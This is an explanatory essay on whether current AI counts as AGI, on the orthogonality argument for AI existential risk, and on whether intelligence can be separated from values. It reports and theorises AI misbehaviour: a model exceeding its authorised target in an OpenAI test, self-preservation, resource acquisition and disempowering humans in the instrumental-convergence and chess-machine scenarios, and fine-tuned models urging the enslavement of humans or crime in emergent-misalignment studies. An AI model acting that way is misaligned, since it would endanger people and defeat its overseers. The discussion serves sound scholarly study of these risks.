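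*Nature* also published replies. In one, the April 2026 letter *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but he says engineers do know how language models work, because they built them to predict the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism explains what the models do without any need for intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

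Explaining how a system works doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, because the explanation can be an account of how it manages to be intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. We can also know what a model was trained to do without knowing how it solves a particular problem. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities arose.

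Another reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describes an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as proof that similar outputs can come from different processes. But anyone can detect this difference in behaviour by recording confidence as well as verdicts, so it supports wider tests at least as much as it supports looking inside the models.

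They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments. They cite Legg and Hutter, but that definition leaves out how an agent gets its results, so it can't support a complaint about process. There was also never a single original standard. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

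### Bodies and goals

Some critics hold that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this view an "anthropocentric bias", because people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people did not think he was less intelligent because of it.

Daniel Story points out in the Daily Nous discussion that Chen and colleagues' definition is anthropocentric. If human-level intelligence means being able to do almost every cognitive task a human can, then critics who mention physical tasks are only applying that standard. Finding keys in an untidy kitchen, for example, takes perception, memory and planning as well as hands.

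Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows for exceptions, or that moving around isn't a cognitive task. But their verdict would then depend on what "cognitive" means, which, as Feser complains, they never explain. If it means "requiring intelligence", their definition of intelligence is circular.

Chen and colleagues' more promising answer is to treat humans as an example of general intelligence, not as the measure of it. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently. People can't, but we still consider them generally intelligent. By the same reasoning, a machine needn't do everything that people can do. This seems right, but it means giving up the informal definition. If no species' abilities set the standard, Chen and colleagues have to say what people and radio aliens have in common that a pocket calculator lacks, and breadth and depth are only the start of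 an answer.

Will Conner, in the same discussion, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals, but they say a system can be intelligent without doing so. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner objects that this merely asserts the point in dispute. Chen and colleagues also say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but that doesn't show whether autonomy matters for generality.

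Much depends on which goals Conner means. Models already adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports an OpenAI test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task stays within its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. If intermediate goals count, Conner is wrong that language models are in principle incapable of forming goals. If he means deciding which tasks are worth doing, the oracle can't do that, and it isn't obvious that good answers alone make it generally intelligent.

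### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra in early September, two executives claimed that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the public to "the AGI era" and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to the Tribune, he also wrote in the post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon be running.

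Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, as the AGI Society observed a few days later. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already announced AGI once in 2026, based on the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he had recently treated the term as meaningless. Both men's companies profit if people believe the claim. It could still be true, but nobody can check it without a definition.

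Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's own charter, but that would have required evidence from many occupations. Astra's 72.6% success rate on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is relevant to only some of them.

To supply what the executives had left out, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found evidence on several abilities but gaps in the evidence on others. For the Turing test, for instance, it had only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. A company's models may together be able to do almost everything even if no single model can. OpenAI, for example, had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but said that a more capable internal model had produced it. Astra formalised and verified the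 proof.

UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports that Marcus replied to Huang and Brockman that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence. He referred to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases, but three call for books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. A system that failed all three could score at most seven, so reaching eight requires at least one achievement that very few people ever manage, much like Chen and colleagues' third tier. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still match an ordinary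 person.

### Contested, or only vague on approach?

Aguilera Briones checked a claim much like Chen and colleagues' against six approaches to defining AGI. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the approach counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of levels | No |
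| A human-like profile of abilities | No |
| Efficient learning | No |
| Replacing paid work | Not enough evidence |
| Nothing, because it rejects the yes-or-no question | No verdict |

One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may be out of date. But the table shows how people can agree about a system but still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Aguilera Briones explains this with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts "essentially contested", meaning that people who understand them perfectly well will never stop disputing how to apply them. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because they value different things and "democracy" is a term of approval. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie attributed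 to such concepts, but leaves open whether it has them all. If this explanation is right, we can't expect better models to end the dispute.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is less pessimistic about the term. He compares "AGI" to "the Bay Area", the region around San Francisco. The name works well as a destination for a driver leaving Los Angeles, and the passengers start to argue about whether they have arrived only when they get near the edge. On this view, "AGI" was a useful term while AGI was far away and became vague as researchers got closer. The comparison also suggests that the argument should fade once models are well past the threshold, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco doubts that they are in the Bay Area.

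Some of the evidence fits Irving's account. One philosopher on Leiter Reports says that models have had human-level intelligence for more than two years, while another reader thinks the bar could reasonably be set at peak human ability, which models haven't reached. These two may be setting different thresholds on the same scale. Marcus seems to be using that scale too, since he named his tasks in advance and a model could complete them.

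Progress toward human-level AI may have several dimensions, however. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways. GPT-5, which scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, was well past human level in the first and had made no progress toward it in the second. The argument over whether such systems have human-level intelligence could last until their weakest abilities catch up.

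Maudlin and Feser don't fit Irving's account at all. Feser compares AI to stage magic. He thinks computers can only simulate intelligence, however capable they become, just as a conjuror's methods can produce only illusions. Aguilera Briones predicts this kind of disagreement, but values don't seem to be the cause. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Feser rejects that theory, and he could do so while sharing all their values. Values matter more in the choice between a charter that counts only paid work and a test that counts common sense.

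So the dispute involves all three kinds of unclarity, and a stated threshold would remove only some of it. A threshold would have let people check Huang's announcement, and it might settle the argument between Marcus and Chen. But if two companies wrote Marcus and Brundage's eight-task rule into a contract, Maudlin could agree that a machine had met the terms and still deny that it was intelligent.

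## Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Maudlin could deny that a machine was intelligent and still be afraid of what it might do. But the best-known philosophical argument for that fear uses the word "intelligence" in both of its premises, perhaps in different senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

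1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

The singularity claim goes back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The orthogonality thesis then removes an obvious reason for optimism, that anything so intelligent would also be good.

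### Why a clever machine might want anything

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains the orthogonality thesis using a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to the thesis, more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent, so a machine could be brilliant and care only about making paperclips or counting grains of sand. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

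The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a machine's goals will be random, or that its designers can easily give it the goals they want. Bostrom adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is to promote human welfare.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there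 are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty it needs to understand them.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains why even a machine that only wants to count sand might be dangerous. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so he expects intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine that wanted to make just 32 paperclips could find a use for unlimited resources, because it could keep checking that it had really made 32. A machine that wanted digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, but it would destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits by doing so.

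### The objection

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the singularity claim, superintelligence means more of the intelligence people have. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is general intelligence, which seems to include reflecting on one's own goals. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only instrumental, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. So the premises establish that a system with enough general intelligence would be out of control, and that a system with any amount of instrumental intelligence could have any goal. The conclusion requires a single system that is out of control and could have any goal.

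Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what is true of instrumental intelligence need not be true of general intelligence. Any level of driving skill is compatible with any destination, but an ambulance driver on duty can't go just anywhere, because the job includes driving skill and also duties that restrict the destination. Müller and Cannon suspect that general intelligence restricts goals in the same way.

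To make the argument valid, its defenders have to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon try both.

### Could a general intelligence have any goal?

Suppose that both premises are about general intelligence. People can think about their goals, including on ethical grounds, and change them. Someone whose parents had brought them up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon see four ways in which it might nevertheless keep acting on a terrible goal:

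- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to reflect on them but doesn't.
- It reflects on them but never revises them.
- It revises them but doesn't act on the revised goals.

They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They conclude that orthogonality for general intelligence would need "very substantial new arguments".

This conclusion does not follow. The human example shows that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals, but the orthogonality thesis denies only that general intelligence guarantees good ones. One possible agent that is generally intelligent and keeps a terrible goal is enough to support the thesis. People also reach opposite conclusions after reflection, or use their intelligence to defend what they already wanted.

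Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the thesis. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a machine nothing to discover by reflecting. They object that people who warn about extinction could then only mean that it is bad by their own standards, and could not discuss the matter with someone who had other standards. They add that nobody who makes the argument has stated or defended this assumption.

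The other assumption is that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, while Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it. Müller and Cannon doubt that moral insight without motivation is possible, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still be strongly motivated to do other things, as the paperclip machine is to make paperclips.

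### Could a purely instrumental intelligence be dangerous?

Suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at finding good moves but wasn't dangerous, because it had no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider a wider range of actions. In a scenario from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, a machine with the goal of playing the best possible chess calculates that it needs more computing power and a reliable electricity supply, and that it must survive. It might even calculate that killing everyone is the safest way to ensure that it can keep playing.

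Müller and Cannon reply that a machine that can step back from the chessboard like this has more than instrumental intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can think like the general, it is hard to see why it would not also ask whether the war is worth fighting.

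Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". On the usual view, it can think that it will lose if someone switches it off, that bribing its opponent would help, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. It supposedly can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. They say this distinction "seems to be arbitrary". They find no notion of intelligence broad enough to include the ability to threaten humanity but narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection.

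But a principle separates the dangerous thoughts, which are all about how to win at Go, from the ethical ones, which are about whether to try. The general who gives up a battle is thinking about how to win the war, not whether to. Hutter's AIXI shows that one can at least define a general intelligence that never considers whether its rewards are worth having, and Müller and Cannon acknowledge that it has no room for revising them. But AIXI exists only in theory, so it doesn't settle whether a machine that someone could build would be like that.

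### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), defends the argument by reading both premises as being about instrumental intelligence. He goes through the four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and that it would act on its revised goals, because by a machine's goals he means whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, and suggests that this may depend on its design.

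His case rests on the remaining possibility, that it would reflect but hardly ever revise. Imagine that a paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some way of comparing the two goals, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. If $U$ is that number, it switches only if

$$E[U \mid \text{switch}] > E[U \mid \text{keep}]$$

If a paperclip-maximizing machine expects a million paperclips after switching goals and a trillion otherwise, it keeps its goal. It would make far fewer paperclips if it cared about ecosystems instead, so it will nearly always choose not to switch. This is Bostrom's point about keeping one's final goals.

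Häggström also gives a case in which the machine would switch goals. An even more powerful AI captures it and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The machine actually replaces its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom allows for similar exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it.

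The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine stopped making paperclips for that reason, its goal would have been something like maximising paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than just maximising paperclips.

He then discusses the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have. A thought could be "accessible" to a machine because the machine can consider it, or because the machine can also come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including the claim that killing all humans is bad, but it may not accept that claim. Intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose "bad" means "has negative utility for the machine", and the machine cares only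 about winning at Go. Killing everyone without affecting any games then has a utility of exactly zero, so the claim is false for this machine and rejecting it is a sign of intelligence.

The moon comparison works only if moral words refer to the speaker's own goals, and people don't use them that way. A machine that had read a few novels would know that "murder is bad" doesn't mean that murder hurts one's chances at Go. Häggström's answer is more convincing. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering, the machine could work out that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to care. It could even use its understanding of ethics to predict people's behaviour, or to persuade them to give it more time to play Go. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so he sees no need to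 treat general intelligence as more than instrumental.

His explanation of why people change their goals is less flattering than Müller and Cannon's. He suggests that people try out different purposes partly because they don't know what they want. The closest human equivalent to the paperclip machine's steadiness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Confusion may explain many human changes of heart, but someone who gives up a cruel ambition might say they had discovered it was wrong, and calling that confusion assumes there was nothing to discover.

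### Truths that would move any rational agent

Häggström recognises that a machine might abandon paperclips if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and says that if it holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine fails. He also concedes that his reply to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it". The reply assumes that a machine can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out.

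Müller and Cannon don't say they are moral realists, but Häggström thinks their argument presupposes moral realism. He also rejects their claim that people who aren't realists can't discuss whether extinction is bad, since he is sceptical of moral realism himself and discusses ethics almost daily. But Müller and Cannon's objection does need something like the Tall Order. Without it, a machine could reflect on its goals any number of times and never have a reason to prefer human survival to paperclips.

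Even the Tall Order wouldn't guarantee human survival. If the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. Müller and Cannon say some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it. So making a machine moral and aligning it with human interests might be different projects.

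Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If $p$ is the probability that the Tall Order is true and $q$ is the probability of catastrophe if it is false, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \ge (1 - p)\,q$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, for example, the risk is at least 7%. This is a reasonable way to treat an unsolved philosophical problem, but it needs a separate estimate of $q$. The orthogonality thesis can't provide one, since it implies only that dangerous goals are possible.

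Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, they would all settle in one place. Between these extremes, there may be a handful of stable goals, some much better for people than others. Alignment would then mean starting a machine with goals close enough to a good one.

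### Would knowing what is right be enough?

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence might not be moral. Dung considers people who can write excellent ethics papers and give good advice but feel no motivation to do what they say is right. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists don't deny that such people exist, but say they don't make genuine moral judgments, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't sincere.

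This is a good reply to anyone who infers good behaviour from internalism alone. The Tall Order, however, also says that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths. If learning them requires genuine moral judgments, a machine incapable of such judgments is a counterexample to that claim. A realist could insist that such a machine lacks something intelligence requires. The argument is then about what "intelligence" means again, and Bostrom defined it as instrumental skill, which leaves out the capacity for moral judgment.

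Dung also cites a 2020 survey of philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

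*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. The argument depends mainly on the second condition, which a paperclip machine might not meet. The paper also says that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them. If so, even a genuine moral agent might behave badly.

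Other philosophers dispute Häggström's claim that machines will keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. It pursues paperclips until the change, and afterwards paperclips are no longer its goal, so it is never irrational. This may be right about what rationality requires, but Häggström only needs to predict what the machine will do. A machine that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips won't choose to change its goal, whether or not rationality requires it to keep that goal. Its goals could still change in some other way, such as through further training. Even if the machine is free to abandon paperclips, its new goal may be no safer, such as making staples.

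### Can the argument do without the word?

The equivocation is real in the argument as Müller and Cannon state it. A machine that beats people in virtually all domains ought to beat them at thinking about what to want, and Bostrom's thesis deliberately leaves that out. But the argument doesn't need such a machine. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than people in only some strategically important domains. One could therefore restate the argument in terms of abilities:

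1. Developers may build AI systems that are good enough at planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and acquiring resources that nobody can stop them.
2. Those abilities don't guarantee goals that are compatible with human survival.
3. Therefore, such systems pose an existential risk.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) already uses orthogonality in roughly this weaker form, in which a system's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Joe Carlsmith's version of the risk argument (examined in detail in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) is about "powerful and agentic" AI systems, and none of its premises mention intelligence.

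Thorstad points out that the restated argument still doesn't show that an AI would seize power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems are likely to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. Developers will surely get some goals wrong, but a mistake can be harmless, as when a system slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

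Restating the argument this way also brings the two sides closer together. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be superintelligent. Safety engineers don't need to settle that question, because a machine that can defeat every attempt to switch it off is dangerous whether or not it counts as superintelligent.

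Part of their objection remains, as the question of whether a machine could acquire the dangerous abilities without also acquiring scruples. Häggström's paperclip machine does so only because he describes it that way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence can be separated from values. Classical decision theory does treat what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables, which makes the paperclip machine easy to describe, but this isn't evidence that training would produce one.

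## Can intelligence be separated from goals and values?

Whether anyone could build a brilliant machine with an arbitrary goal is partly a question of evidence, and Mitchell thinks the evidence is against it. Her December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine objects to the usual picture of superintelligent AI, a machine that outdoes people at every cognitive task but has no goals until its makers insert some. Her argument goes roughly like this:

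1. In people, intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals and values, a sense of self, and a social and cultural environment.
2. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of an intelligence that lacks these and waits for someone to supply a goal.
3. So a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals as people do, through a social and cultural upbringing.
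4. So until we understand what intelligence is and how separable it is from the rest, we can't define the alignment problem.

The second step is weaker than it sounds. Psychologists and neuroscientists study people and animals, which all evolved with needs of their own. Their failure to find a mind without goals is therefore little evidence about whether an engineer could make one, just as nothing in the study of birds in 1900 showed that a propeller would work.

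Mitchell adds that belief in a pure intelligence has led to many failed predictions. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists many failures, from the thinking machines promised in the 1960s to the self-driving cars promised for 2020. But she blames them on several mistakes, including the assumption that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. That assumption alone could explain the failed prediction about cars. The belief that intelligence can be described "purely", apart from any particular agent's goals and biases, appears as a fifth fallacy in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report that summarises one of her talks.

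Mitchell (2019) makes the claim most boldly in a newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, where she suggests that emotions and "irrational" biases may be what makes people generally intelligent. "I can't prove it," she admits. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not", because people can't use their neurons to add up a grocery bill. Language models partly support his guess. They run on chips that do trillions of calculations a second, yet early models often got long multiplications wrong. But models can now pass such problems to a calculator program, so this human-like limitation turned out to be easy to work around.

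### What has dated

Several of Mitchell's remarks about AI systems no longer hold. She wrote the column within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and said that attempts to teach machines ethics hadn't been particularly useful in getting them to reason about real situations. Chatbots now reason about such situations routinely, though not always well. She described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals by watching them, as the method many alignment researchers found most promising. Attention has since moved to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues recall in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that these models turned out to acquire a great deal of common sense and knowledge of human norms without anyone encoding it by hand.

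She also doubted that a technique for teaching robots to do backflips, in which people choose the better of two video clips, could teach anything as subtle as kindness. Developers now use much the same technique to make chatbots helpful and polite, but people compare answers instead of clips. Her complaint that language models can't tell truth from falsehood has held up better, since they still make things up. Her 2019 forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" looks much more doubtful now that academics argue in *Nature* that it already exists.

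The machine she objected to, which surpasses people at everything but stays "oddly mechanical", is more like a chess program than a language model. A language model learns its knowledge and its manners from the same human writing. This is not much like a childhood, but it is closer to the upbringing in her third step than anything that existed when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, so language models are a reasonable test of her view.

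### The exchange with Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a superintelligent climate control system told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels. It decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. In a 2019 article, Mitchell replies that such a machine would lack common sense. She says that "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how a generally intelligent machine pursued its objectives, because general intelligence can't exist without them.

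Russell and Mitchell debated on the podcast The Munk Debates in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of true AI is one of today's "great existential risks". Russell argued for the motion. The Computing Community Consortium reports that he compared AI systems to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. A system with the fixed objective of maximising clicks likewise treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. Mitchell answered that true AI was too far off to be a short-term risk and that we would do better to study intelligence. She also said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple request would lack common sense that even people have, and that it would be a mistake to call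 it superhumanly intelligent.

Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell agrees that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but says "They are none of its concern" if its objective doesn't mention them.

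Like Häggström, Russell separates knowing what people want from caring about it, and the distinction applies to Mitchell's example too. A con artist needs to understand very well what his victims want. People know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because sex leads to children, but they use contraception anyway, and reminding them of the drive's purpose wouldn't change their plans. The climate machine would be just as dangerous whether or not Mitchell calls it intelligent.

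Her argument holds for one kind of accident. The backwards-driving Roomba had no information that its owner cared about his furniture, and better understanding should make such mistakes rarer. It should do little to stop a machine that understands the request but acts on a different goal.

Russell's reply also covers only machines that optimise a fixed objective. Those are the machines that he says won't, "by definition", recognise people's problems as problems. He treats the orthogonality thesis as a given for engineers who build such machines, but Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent machine would be one. If it had to pick up its goals along with its knowledge, it might come to care about people while learning about them.

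### What brain injuries show

The best support for Mitchell's first premise comes from research on people with brain injuries. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a pathe called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery to remove a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests. Given a social problem on paper, he could list ways to handle it and predict their results. But he felt very little emotion, and he couldn't make decisions in real life. He might spend an afternoon working out the best principle for sorting some documents, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

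In the 1990s, Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara tested patients with similar injuries on a card game. Two decks paid \$100 a card but included losses totaling \$1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of \$250. The other two paid only \$50 a card but included losses totaling \$250 in every ten, for a net gain of \$250. Healthy players gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept going back to the first, some of them even after they could say which decks were bad. To explain this, Damasio proposed that emotion normally marks some options as bad before people finish reasoning about them.

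That explanation is disputed. In the original game, the bad decks look good at first because the big losses come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, and patients with this damage then played normally. The patients may have struggled with the original game because they had trouble unlearning a first impression rather than because they lacked emotional warnings. Still, few neuroscientists would now describe human decision-making as pure calculation with feelings added. To act sensibly, a person has to find some things more worth doing than others, and quickly enough for everyday decisions.

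However, this supports only the claim that intelligent action needs *some* values. Elliot had difficulty because nothing mattered enough to him. The paperclip machine can always rank two options, so his case doesn't suggest that it would be bad at planning.

Evidence that intelligence needs *good* values is much harder to find. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had suffered frontal brain damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and scored normally on intelligence tests, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Two patients are a very small sample. Mitchell could also say that the tests missed part of intelligence, since both patients' lives went badly. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues covered a larger sample from the wider population and found no consistent relation between psychopathic traits and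 general mental ability.

### Small changes with wide effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way could change its conduct in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's notice of the published paper, reports that the new model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For instance, when someone asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

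Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 test questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers produced misalignment, while correct answers in the same domains did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

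The same thing happened when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, without any examples, only by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains something like it. To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

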